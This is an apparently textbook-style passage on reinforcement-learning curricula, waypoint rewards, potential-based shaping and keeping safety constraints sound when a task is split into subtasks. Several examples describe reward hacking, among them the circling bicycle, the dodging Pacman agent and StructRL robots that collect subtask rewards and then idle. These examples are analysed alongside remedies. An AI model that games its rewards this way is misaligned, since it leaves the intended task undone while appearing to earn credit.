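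R3 cuts every solution the same way, however hard the problem is. AdaBack, from Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, sets the prefix length separately for each problem. It reveals a random fraction $\rho$ of the solution and checks the group's average reward. If that average is below a threshold, AdaBack draws the next fraction from the range above $\rho$. Otherwise it draws from between 0 and $\rho$.

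To test this on a task with many steps, Amani and colleagues built a chain of 16 calculations. A guess gets each calculation right half the time, so guessing solves the whole chain once in 65,536 attempts on average. With AdaBack, a Llama model with one billion parameters learned the task in under 700 training iterations. R3 reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations, and imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model only the correct format.

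The difference was much smaller on real maths problems, which have fewer steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the one-billion-parameter model scored 39.2% with AdaBack and 41.5% with R3. On the harder DeepScaleR set, it scored 9.0% with AdaBack and 6.6% with R3. This fits the pattern in the mazes, where a mixture of starting points did well on short tasks and a gradual order helped more on long ones. AdaBack brought no benefit when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems.

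BREAD gives the model a prefix of an expert's solution only when the model's own attempts fail. It divides the solution into ten parts and searches for a prefix length at which the model gets some answers right and some wrong. It lengthens the prefix if every answer is wrong and shortens it if every answer is right. The table shows percentage accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5 model.

| Model and problem set | GRPO alone | Imitation of all solutions, then GRPO | BREAD |
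|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, NuminaMath | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

BREAD improved on GRPO alone in every row, but it clearly beat both alternatives only in the last row. On MATH, imitation followed by GRPO did about as well as BREAD, but it used every expert solution, while BREAD used fewer than a fifth of them.

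Newer designs choose the starting point in different ways. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) begins with a full pass over the problems with none of the solutions revealed. After each pass, it reveals one more segment of a problem's solution if every attempt failed, and hides one if any succeeded. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) applies the principle of Go-Explore and needs no reference solution. It restarts the model from the points in its own attempts where its next-token predictions were most uncertain.

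### Does the skill transfer to the whole problem?

Learning to finish a solution is only useful if the model can later solve the problem from the beginning. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *POPE* with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They selected problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row and, for each one, looked for the shortest prefix of a human solution that led to at least one success. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without the prefix.

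The table gives success rates in per cent. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions whose problems the model attempted without a prefix. The hard problems are the ones it trained on.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with and without prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
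| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, plus prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |

The gains of 6.8 and 3.4 percentage points on HMMT are the best evidence of transfer, since those problems were new. On AIME, the prefixes made almost no difference once the training included easy problems. Their largest effect was to keep the model improving on the hard problems. Without prefixes, nearly all the rewards came from the easy problems, so training mostly improved the model on problems it was already solving.

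Practice from a prefix can help a model solve the original problem even if the model could never have written the prefix. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because the model often goes back over earlier steps while it continues a solution, and so also practises in states close to the original problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the prefix. It then solved more problems with a prefix but fewer without one, as their explanation predicts.

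Zhang, Huang and colleagues also found that a model trained on problems with 40% of the solution revealed got better at problems with none of it revealed. These experiments all used models with at most seven billion parameters, so they give little evidence of how much the strongest current models would gain.

### Resets, single routes and unvisited starts

Outside text, the main obstacle is getting the agent to the starting point. Like DiRL, the backward algorithm relies on saved states, which a physical robot can't reload. Replaying the recorded actions instead works only if they always have the same effect. It also uses up time, as *TopoExplore* (2026) explains for Go-Explore. If an attempt may last 1,000 steps and the starting point is 900 steps in, only 100 are left for practice. A guide policy can cope with some variation, but its errors affect where the agent starts. Uchendu and colleagues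 note that a guide trained to stand still could make learning slower than random exploration.

A single recording also concentrates practice around one route, as midpoints do when they all come from similar trajectories. If the recorded run in the nine-room building goes through the centre room, the agent gets little practice in the west room and may fail if it has to start there. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) addresses this in two phases. The agent first practises from starting points that move backward along each demonstration, then trains from the task's ordinary starting states in order of increasing difficulty.

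Some starting points may lie where the final policy never goes. If the recorded run detours through the south-east room before reaching the centre room, the backward algorithm will spend several stages teaching the agent to leave a room that a good policy never enters. The opposite mismatch, where the agent ends up in states it never practised from, does more harm. Salimans and Chen found that their agent could rarely reach the exact states it had practised from, so it had to manage from similar ones. They report that their method handled this challenge well in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall.

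Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out another problem with language models, which is that a small model may be unable to follow an expert's reasoning at all. It then fails even when the prefix contains nearly the whole solution, so there is no easy first stage from which to work backward.

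## Rewarding waypoints and the cost of forced routes

An experimenter who can't start the agent partway along a route can still reward it for reaching each waypoint. Every attempt begins at the ordinary start, and a single policy learns the whole task. The waypoint rewards give the agent something to learn from long before it first completes the task. They also change what the agent is trying to maximise, so the highest total reward may no longer come from completing the task well, or at all.

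### Eight sweeps or three

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculated how much such rewards can save. They used value iteration, in which each sweep updates every state by the rule

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\,[\,R + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Zhai and colleagues use the example of a four-by-four grid with walls, where the goal is eight steps from the start. If only the goal gives a reward, each sweep carries its value one step further back, so the start has a value of zero until the eighth sweep. They then add two rewarded waypoints, which divide the route into stretches of at most three steps. Values spread from the goal and both waypoints at once, so after three sweeps the agent can get from the start to the goal by always taking the action with the highest value.

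In general, waypoint rewards reduce the number of sweeps from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest stretch:

$$D(s_0, g) \quad\text{to}\quad \max\{D(s_0, w_1),\, D(w_1, w_2),\, \dots,\, D(w_N, g)\}$$

Here $D$ is the distance in steps. With a waypoint every ten steps, the 40-step route through the nine-room building would need 10 sweeps instead of 40.

The agent still finds the shortest route if it can visit each waypoint only once per attempt and every route to the goal passes through all the waypoints in the same order. The proof also requires that actions are deterministic and that every waypoint gives the same positive reward.

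Ordinary Q-learning, which has to discover the effects of its actions, also benefited from waypoint rewards. In a maze with a single route, Zhai and colleagues marked the waypoints with circles that disappeared when the agent reached them. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with waypoint rewards reached the goal, compared with 10 of 100 without them.

The disappearing circles matter because an agent can walk through a real doorway repeatedly. A designer can reward only the first crossing, but the state must then record whether the agent has already received the reward. Otherwise, the same square would need one value before the reward and another after it.

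### Longer routes with more rewards

Most tasks have several routes to the goal, and the waypoints on them differ. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for suitable reward sizes, an agent in such a task heads for the nearest waypoint it can reach directly, even if that waypoint is on a longer route. It learns to reach the goal after less training than with a sparse reward, but it may not learn the shortest way there.

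The experiment used a grid with locked doors, where agents earned 2 points for picking up a key or opening a door. The shortest route took 12 steps, while the longest took 24 but had more doors. The table shows the average number of steps trained agents took.

| Training episodes | Goal worth 10 points | Goal worth 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
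| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

After 150 episodes, nearly all the agents reached the goal with either reward. When the goal was worth 10 points, further training led every agent to the 24-step route, where it collected 12 points from keys and doors.

The discount factor of 0.9 explains the difference. A goal worth 10 points is worth $10 \times 0.9^{11}$ = 3.1 at the start of the short route and $10 \times 0.9^{23}$ = 0.9 at the start of the long one. The extra keys and doors can make up for the 2.2-point loss. When the goal is worth 1,000 points, the long route loses about 225, far more than its keys and doors can add. Still, the agents took over 1,000 episodes to switch to the short route, because they had to learn its value all the way back from the goal.

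### Rewards that the agent can collect again

Zhai and colleagues also tried four sets of rewards in a version of Pacman in which the player has to eat all the food before a ghost catches it. The player received 10 points for winning and −10 for losing. The table gives win rates as percentages.

| Reward for food | Reward for each step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
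|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 89.5 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 | 98.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 97.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12.9 |

Food rewards made learning much faster but hardly changed the final win rate. A reward for survival left the win rate at 12.9% after 2,500 episodes, even though Pacman has to survive to win. Pacman can earn this reward at every step, whereas it can eat each piece of food only once. Before discounting, dodging the ghost for ten steps earns as much as winning. The agent concentrated on dodging, neglected the food and eventually got caught.

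A short calculation shows when a repeatable reward becomes dangerous. Suppose a waypoint pays $b$ on every visit, and the agent can leave it and return in $L$ steps. The goal is $d$ steps away, pays $B$ and ends the attempt. Circling for ever is worth

$$b\gamma^{L-1} + b\gamma^{2L-1} + b\gamma^{3L-1} + \cdots = \frac{b\,\gamma^{L-1}}{1-\gamma^L}$$

and going straight to the goal is worth $B\gamma^{d-1}$. Circling therefore pays more if

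$$\frac{b}{B} > \gamma^{\,d-L}\,(1-\gamma^L)$$

Suppose the waypoint in the nine-room building is the middle square of the centre room, 20 steps from the goal. The agent can step off it and back on in two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a goal reward of 1, the limit is $0.9^{18} \times 0.19$, or about 0.029, so a waypoint reward of 0.03 would keep the agent in the centre room for ever. Making the agent value the future more doesn't help, because raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.017.

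In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 100 at the waypoint and 10 at the goal, and it can stay on the waypoint by walking into a wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so value iteration never produces a policy that reaches the goal. Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small, and they point out that the rewards for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 fit this advice. That agent got 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 6 for destroying a building, which can happen only once, but 0.006 for gaining gold.

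In a well-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, but they did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Each lap of a circle 30 metres across earns the reward for 30 metres of progress and returns the bicycle to where it started.

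### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle as much for riding away as it earns for getting closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Besides the ordinary reward, a step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

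$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt that goes from $s_0$ to $s_T$ in $T$ steps, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\,\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\,] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the centre room has a potential of 0.1, the south room has a potential of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering the centre room earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Going straight back costs 0.1, which is also worth 0.09 after one step of discounting, so the loop earns nothing in total. Waiting in the centre room costs 0.01 per step.

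If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, the extra rewards always total $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. The same argument from any later state shows that shaping lowers all the action values in that state by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The best action therefore stays the best. This guarantee has several conditions:

- The potential can depend only on the state. If it counts the waypoints reached so far, the state has to include that count.
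- The extra reward must use the same discount factor as the task.
- The potential must be zero when an attempt ends. Otherwise, an agent that runs out of time in the dead-end room, right next to the goal, could keep some credit for being close.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward that depends only on the transition is safe in every environment. Other kinds can still be harmless in a particular task, as they are on Zhai and colleagues' single route.

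The method can reward waypoints as well as distance. In the grid with locked doors, the potential could be 2 points for every key picked up and door opened. The extra rewards would cancel out by the end of the attempt, so the agent would compare only 3.1 with 0.9 and prefer the short route, even with a goal worth 10 points. Zhai and colleagues object that good potentials are hard to construct and that designers usually have to approximate them with neural networks. This objection is fair for estimating distances, but weaker for counting waypoints that a program can already detect.

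Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that these extra rewards have the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial action values. Shaping is thus a first guess that experience can correct. A bad guess, such as straight-line closeness to the goal in the nine-room building, can still take a lot of experience to correct.

### What a forced waypoint costs

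Potential-based shaping leaves the agent free to skip a waypoint. When a task consists of separate subtasks, the agent has to visit the waypoint even if a better route misses it. The detour adds

$$D(s,w) + D(w,g) - D(s,g)$$

steps. Suppose a designer takes a waypoint from a recorded run that wandered into the middle of the south-east room. The agent needs 20 steps to get there and another 40 to reach the goal, since it has to leave by the door it came in through. It will take at least 60 steps instead of 40, however well it learns both subtasks.

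A waypoint can also suit one starting position and not another. An agent that starts in the middle of the north-west room is 20 steps from the goal, but it needs 40 steps if it must first visit the middle of the centre room.

Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it collects the most reward of any policy that the division into subtasks allows. In the south-east room example, that policy takes the 60-step route. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. This is a weaker requirement, because the best way to finish one subtask may leave the agent badly placed for the next.

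His example has two rooms with two doors between them. A robot in the left room must reach a goal in the right room, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step. The goal is two steps from the upper door and six from the lower door. If the first subtask is only to leave the left room, a robot near the lower door will use that door, even when the upper one would give a shorter route overall.

In the nine-room building, the same mistake can make the goal unreachable. Suppose one subtask is "leave the centre room" and the agent stands three steps east of the middle. The one-way door to the dead-end room is two steps away and the north door is eight. The recursively optimal policy takes the one-way door, so the agent never reaches the goal. The hierarchically optimal policy takes the north door and reaches the goal in 23 steps.

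The designer can correct this by giving each exit the value of continuing from there. In Dietterich's example, the two doors would get −2 and −6. In the centre room, the north door would get −15 and the one-way door a large penalty, such as −100. The agent would then compare −8 − 15 = −23 with −2 − 100 = −102 and choose the north door. But these values are usually unknown until the agent has learned the rest of the task. One can learn them by starting from guesses and solving the subtasks repeatedly, but Dietterich notes that this isn't always faster than solving the whole task in one piece. In his own experiments, he gave the desirable exits 0 and the others a fixed penalty.

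Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets the agent learn a subtask without knowing what comes next, so it can reuse the same policy in several places. He also warns that badly defined subtasks can produce endless loops. For example, if the right room's subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot will leave from most squares because a door is closer than the goal. The left room's subtask then sends it back to the right room. The robot ends up looping much like the circling bicycle, even though there is no waypoint reward.

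Making the waypoint optional is one way to avoid forcing the agent onto a worse route. Dietterich notes that if the agent can also choose single actions at any time, it still converges to the best policy for the whole task, although the extra choices may slow its learning.

### Gated subtask rewards for robots

Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *StructRL*, apply several of these lessons to vision-language-action models. Their method rewards a robot for parts of a household task as follows:

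1. Before training, a language model divides the instruction into subtasks that a program can check in the simulator, and puts them in order. To pack a lunch, the robot has to open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box.
2. The robot gets a reward for a subtask only after completing all the earlier ones, so closing an empty box earns nothing.
3. Each subtask pays only once per attempt.
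4. The reward is larger if the robot works faster:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\beta}{1 + T_i/T_i^{\text{demo}}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the time since the last rewarded subtask, $T_i^{\text{demo}}$ is the average time in human demonstrations, and $\beta$ is 0.6. A subtask completed at the demonstrators' pace earns a reward of 0.3, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.2. Completing the whole task earns 2.

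The robots had already learned from demonstrations. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the GR00T-N1.5 model succeeded 38.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, 41.5% after training with the best competing method and 49.1% after training with StructRL. The $\pi_{0.5}$ model's success rates were 39.3%, 41.9% and 45.8%.

Most of the gain came from adding subtask rewards. In a separate comparison with GR00T-N1.5, a reward for the finished task alone gave 41.3%, and fixed subtask rewards raised this to 47.4%. The reward for speed added 0.5 percentage points, and the required order added another 1.3. These last two differences are too small to mean much, because the researchers trained each policy only once, though they evaluated it more than once.

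Adding waypoints helped only up to a point. The success rate was 40.2% with none, 45.9% with an average of one per task, 50.4% with five and 37.6% with 52. At the demonstrators' pace, reaching 52 waypoints gives a total reward of 15.6, compared with 2 for completing the task. When Yin and colleagues limited the total waypoint reward in a version with 14 waypoints per task, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%. With five waypoints per task, detecting the same subtasks slightly earlier, before the robot had completed them, lowered success from 50.4% to 47.4%.

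Yin and colleagues did see the robot exploit the reward scheme in some attempts, collecting subtask rewards and then standing idle until time ran out. Rewarding each subtask only once stops the robot from repeating it for more reward, but doesn't make the robot finish the task, and the reward for speed can't cancel rewards already collected. Potential-based rewards would cancel them at the end of the attempt, leaving an idle robot with no net gain, though the experiments don't test whether they would train these models equally well. All the experiments were in simulation, where a program could check exactly whether a subtask was complete.

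### Dividing one reward among subtasks

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes RLDS, a method for language-model agents. RLDS divides the reward for the whole attempt among the subtasks instead of adding new environmental reward for them.

Suppose two attempts at a science experiment both earn 0.4. In one, the agent fails to find all the equipment. In the other, it finds everything but misinterprets the result. Ordinary GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, and applies it equally to every word the model wrote. In RLDS, the model grades each subtask of its own attempt from 1 to 5. If $R$ is the reward for the attempt and $g_k$ is the grade for subtask $k$, that subtask's share is

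$$r_k = R\;\frac{g_k - 1}{\sum_j (g_j - 1)}$$

With a reward of 0.4 and grades of 5, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.27, 0.13 and 0. RLDS compares each share with the group's average for the same subtask and applies the result mainly to the words around the turn that decided the subtask's outcome.

The shares always add up to $R$, so the model can't increase the total by giving itself high grades. The division can still affect training, because the subtasks have different weights. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, planning a path has a weight of 0.35 and avoiding the edges 0.10. A share given to path planning therefore counts 3.5 times as much as an equal share given to avoiding the edges. Dividing the reward doesn't help when every attempt in a group earns zero.

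Terzolo and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks. RLDS scored 11.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake. On two research and question-answering tasks, the differences were within the margin of error. This fits their prediction that RLDS helps most when an agent does well on some subtasks and badly on others. However, RLDS also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and try again, which ordinary GRPO doesn't, so dividing the reward may account for only part of the improvement. Each RLDS training step took 2.4 times as long as a GRPO step on FrozenLake but 11% less time on ScienceWorld, where a retry repeats only the last part of a long attempt.

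Terzolo and colleagues revised their definition of a subtask several times for each task. They recommend defining subtasks as consecutive stages, much like the stretches between waypoints. When they used general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use" instead, the model tended to identify the same turn as decisive for every skill.

### Estimating progress from images

Outside a simulator, a program often can't check directly whether the agent has reached a waypoint. Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, estimate it from images with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description. They divide an expert's trajectory into 20 stages and store two example images of each. For every new image $o$, CLIP and the examples give a probability for each stage, and the reward is the weighted average

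$$\hat r(o) = \sum_{n=1}^{20} w_n\, p(n \mid o)$$

The weights $w_n$ rise from 0 for the first stage to 19 for the last, and the program scales the rewards so that the highest is 1. An image that resembles none of the examples gets a reward of zero.

In a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, it succeeded almost every time within a million steps. It learned faster than with rewards for the three events alone. It learned almost nothing when rewarded for matching a description of the final goal.

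The agent receives this reward at every step. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Choi and colleagues used, waiting forever in the second-to-last stage would be worth (18/19)/(1 − 0.8), or about 4.7. Reaching the goal would be worth only 1 if the attempt ended there without a further reward. The agent's high success rate suggests that some other part of the setup gave it a reason to finish, but a designer who copied only the reward formula could get an agent that waits beside the goal.

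The method failed to teach a simulated humanoid to stand up from camera images. On recorded movements, the estimated stage rose correctly from lying to standing. During training, however, the humanoid got into irrelevant positions that looked similar to the examples, and it earned misleading rewards because the filter for unfamiliar images didn't reject them. Choi and colleagues also blame the difficulty of exploring so many possible positions.

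## When splitting a task breaks its safety constraints

Splitting a task can lead the agent to break a rule of the original task, even if every subtask looks correct on its own. As a basic precaution, every new subtask must inherit the safe set of the subtask it replaces. For example, if the whole task forbids touching the block, both halves must forbid it too.

DiRL and AutoSpec both follow this rule. If the user wants a condition maintained throughout, DiRL applies it to every edge of the graph, and Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a trajectory satisfies the resulting graph exactly when it satisfies the written task. When AutoSpec's AddRefine inserts a waypoint, it copies the old edge's safe set to both new edges. AutoSpec's OrRefine sends the agent on a detour through another region, and the last leg of that detour is an existing edge with its own safe set. OrRefine gives this leg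 the intersection of the two safe sets, so the agent has to obey both.

### Why copying the safe set works

Ambadkar and colleagues call a changed task a refinement if every trajectory that satisfies it also satisfies the original task. A method that produces only refinements is *sound*. Suppose AddRefine replaces an edge $e$ from $u$ to $u'$, with safe set $\beta(e)$, by two edges that pass through a waypoint $u''$. The argument for soundness goes as follows:

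1. Take any trajectory that satisfies the new graph. It follows some path from the first vertex to the last.
2. If that path avoids $u''$, it uses only edges from the old graph, so the trajectory satisfies the old graph as well.
3. If the path includes $u''$, it must run $u \to u'' \to u'$, because $u''$ has no other edges. The trajectory is therefore in the region of $u$ at some step $i$, in the waypoint region at a later step $j$, and in the region of $u'$ at a later step $k$.
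4. All the states from step $i$ to step $j$ lie in $\beta(e)$, because that is the safe set of the first new edge. All the states from step $j$ to step $k$ lie in $\beta(e)$, because the second new edge has the same safe set.
5. So all the states from step $i$ to step $k$ lie in $\beta(e)$. Leaving out the visit at step $j$, the trajectory went from $u$ to $u'$ inside $\beta(e)$, which is what the old edge required.

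This argument holds wherever the waypoint is, even if it lies in a dead end or somewhere the agent can never go. But it requires the constraint to be a set of permitted states, because then two safe stretches always join into a safe whole. Joining two safe stretches can break a constraint that limits a total or depends on what happened earlier.

Step 4 fails if one half loses the constraint. Suppose the waypoint in the nine-room building is the north room, the block stands in the middle of the west room, and only the second subtask forbids touching it. The agent walks north from the start, across the block, into the north-west room, then east into the north room and on to the goal. This trajectory satisfies both subtasks, because the first has no rule about the block and the agent is nowhere near it during the second, but it violates the original task. The agent has no reason to prefer another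 route, since reaching the middle of the north room takes 30 steps this way and 30 through the centre room. A designer could easily cause this by writing a separate reward for each subtask and forgetting the penalty for the block in one of them.

### What soundness leaves open

If a refinement is sound, every trajectory that satisfies the refined task also obeys the original constraints, but a learned policy may not always produce such trajectories. If a policy completes the refined task in 90% of attempts, the agent obeyed the original constraints in those 90%. In the other 10%, it may have run out of time harmlessly, or it may have hit the block. From the success rate alone, we can only conclude that the violation rate is between 0 and 10%.

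The success rate is only an estimate. Even if the agent broke no constraints in the 1,000 test runs that Ambadkar and colleagues use, its true violation rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

Soundness also doesn't cover what happens during training. AutoSpec identifies dangerous areas only from violations, so the agent has to break the constraint, probably many times, before AutoSpec can steer it away from them. This does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot could damage itself or injure someone.

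Finally, a sound method may fail to find a refinement that would have worked. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that no refinement method can be both sound and complete for all tasks with continuous states, because no algorithm can always decide whether a policy reaches a region with a given probability. This doesn't rule out a complete method for simpler cases, such as a finite grid.

### Hand-offs with no safe continuation

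Suppose a cart has to reach a waypoint 3 metres from a wall and then stop without touching the wall. It arrives at the waypoint at 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{4^2}{2 \times 2} = 4 \text{ metres}$$

so it hits the wall, at 2 m/s. The cart broke no constraint during the first subtask and earned its full reward. No policy for the second subtask could have prevented the collision. The split is still sound, because the cart failed the second subtask, but that doesn't help the cart.

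Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of actions from it can prevent an eventual violation. The dead-end room is not unrecoverable in this sense, because an agent can stay there for ever without breaking a rule. The original constraint can still be met after the hand-off if the agent can complete the next subtask safely from every state in which the previous one can end. At 3 metres from the wall, the cart can stop in time from any speed up to $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 3}$, or about 3.46 m/s. A waypoint defined as "3 metres from the wall, at no more than 3.4 m/s" would therefore be safe.

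*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in a grid world where the agent drifts upward at a constant speed and can only steer. An agent trained on an ordinary reach-avoid task, which ends at the target, avoided the obstacles on the way but could reach the target in places from which it was bound to hit an obstacle later.

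Their remedy is to shrink the target. Let $r(s)$ be positive inside the target and $q(s)$ positive wherever the agent is safe. The best safety margin that the agent can maintain from state $s$ onwards is

$$V_A(s) = \max_\pi \min_t q(s_t)$$

The new target function is $\min\{r(s), V_A(s)\}$, which is positive only if the agent is inside the target and can stay safe from there. For the cart, if $q$ is the distance to the wall, $V_A$ at the hand-off is 3 − 4 = −1, so arriving at 4 m/s no longer counts as success. Sharpless and colleagues proved that the ordinary reach-avoid task with this new target has the same best value as the full task of reaching the target and staying safe throughout. The proof assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states.

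When another subtask follows, a policy must both stay safe and end in a state from which the next policy works. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) gives a condition for this. Each skill has a set of entry states, where it may start, and a set of exit states, where it may end. One skill's exit states must lie entirely inside every set of entry states they overlap. If the cart can leave the first skill at any speed up to 4 m/s, but the braking skill may start only at speeds up to 3.46 m/s, the two sets overlap and the condition fails. The cart must therefore finish the first skill at 3.46 m/s or less.

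These conditions are reliable only if the estimates behind them are accurate. According to *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026), rules for switching between controllers can give undesirable results when the value functions are inaccurate, as they often are in reinforcement learning. For example, if the cart's estimate of its stopping distance is half a metre too short, it will accept a hand-off at 3.7 m/s, even though it needs 3.4 metres to stop and has only 3.

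### Constraints that get stricter after a waypoint

Now suppose the cart has no speed limit before the waypoint and a limit of 1 m/s from the waypoint onwards. The moment of the hand-off belongs to both subtasks, so a cart that arrives at 4 m/s breaks the second constraint immediately. Slowing from 4 m/s to 1 m/s takes 3.75 metres, and the cart has to do all of that braking during the first subtask, whose constraint doesn't require it.

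The first subtask can take the later constraint into account if its target includes only states from which the agent can complete the rest of the task. To find those states, one starts with the last subtask and works backward. If $V_2(s)$ is positive whenever the agent can complete everything after the waypoint from state $s$, the first subtask's target function becomes

$$\tilde r_1(s) = \min\{r_1(s),\, V_2(s)\}$$

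At 4 m/s, $V_2$ is negative, so the agent has to slow down before its arrival counts.

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, proved that this way of splitting a sequence of reach-avoid tasks is exact when only the agent's actions affect what happens. This holds whether the constraints get stricter or looser along the way.

They also explain why reaching and avoiding can't be checked separately. In their example, a canoeist wants to cross a river without hitting a rock. The canoeist can stay put and never hit a rock, or cross and hit one on the way. Each goal is achievable from the same starting point, but not both together. Testing one policy for crossing and another for avoiding rocks would therefore wrongly suggest that the task is possible. Working backward avoids this mistake because every subtask keeps its constraint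 and its target already accounts for the later subtasks.

The result is weaker when something such as wind can work against the agent. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, studied this case. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a branch of control theory that calculates from which states a system can reach a target or stay out of danger. Here, the value $V$ is the best result that the agent can guarantee against the worst possible disturbance. For a sequence of $N$ targets $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with constraints $q_1, \dots, q_N$ and a deadline, they proved that

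$$V[r_1,q_1,\dots,r_N,q_N] = V_{RA}\bigl[\min\{r_1,\,V[r_2,q_2,\dots,r_N,q_N]\},\;q_1\bigr] \quad\text{if } q_1 \le q_2$$

where $V_{RA}$ is the value of a single reach-avoid task. The condition $q_1 \le q_2$ means that the first constraint is at least as strict as the second in every state and at every time. To split the whole sequence this way, one needs $q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_N$, so the constraints may loosen after each waypoint but must not grow stricter.

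The paper's counter-example shows how splitting a task can break its safety constraints. A point drifts along a line, like a raft that can't steer. The raft starts at kilometre 0, and the wind pushes it at up to 1 km an hour in either direction. It reaches the waypoint if it is below kilometre 1.5 between hours 1 and 2, or below kilometre 2.75 between hours 3 and 4. After reaching the waypoint, it must stay above kilometre 1.5 between hours 2 and 3. It completes the task if it still has not broken this rule after hour 4.

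The raft succeeds whatever the wind does. Just after hour 1 it can't be much past kilometre 1, so it is always at the waypoint. If it then stays out of the forbidden zone, that visit counts as the hand-off. If it drifts into the zone, it can't get much beyond kilometre 2.5 by the start of the second window, so it reaches the waypoint again. That second visit can count as the hand-off, which means the rule about the zone didn't apply when the raft drifted into it.

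But the backward calculation requires a visit from which success is already certain. During the first window, no position guarantees success, because the wind could still push the raft into the zone. If the wind blows steadily the other way, the raft is at kilometre 3 by hour 3, and there is no second visit. The calculation therefore gives a negative value for a task that always succeeds.

This error is at least on the safe side. The half of Hirsch and colleagues' proof that doesn't use the condition on the constraints shows that the true value is never lower than the calculated one. If the agent can complete the task safely according to the calculation, then it can in fact do so, even if the constraints get stricter. But when the condition is broken, the designer may reject a task that was possible. This holds for exact values, but errors in a learned value function can make the value too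 high or too low.

### Splitting a cost budget

Some constraints limit a total, such as fuel used or damage suffered. Copying such a constraint to every subtask doesn't enforce the total. If the whole task has a fuel limit of 10 units and each of two subtasks gets the same limit, the agent can use 20 units without exceeding either subtask's limit.

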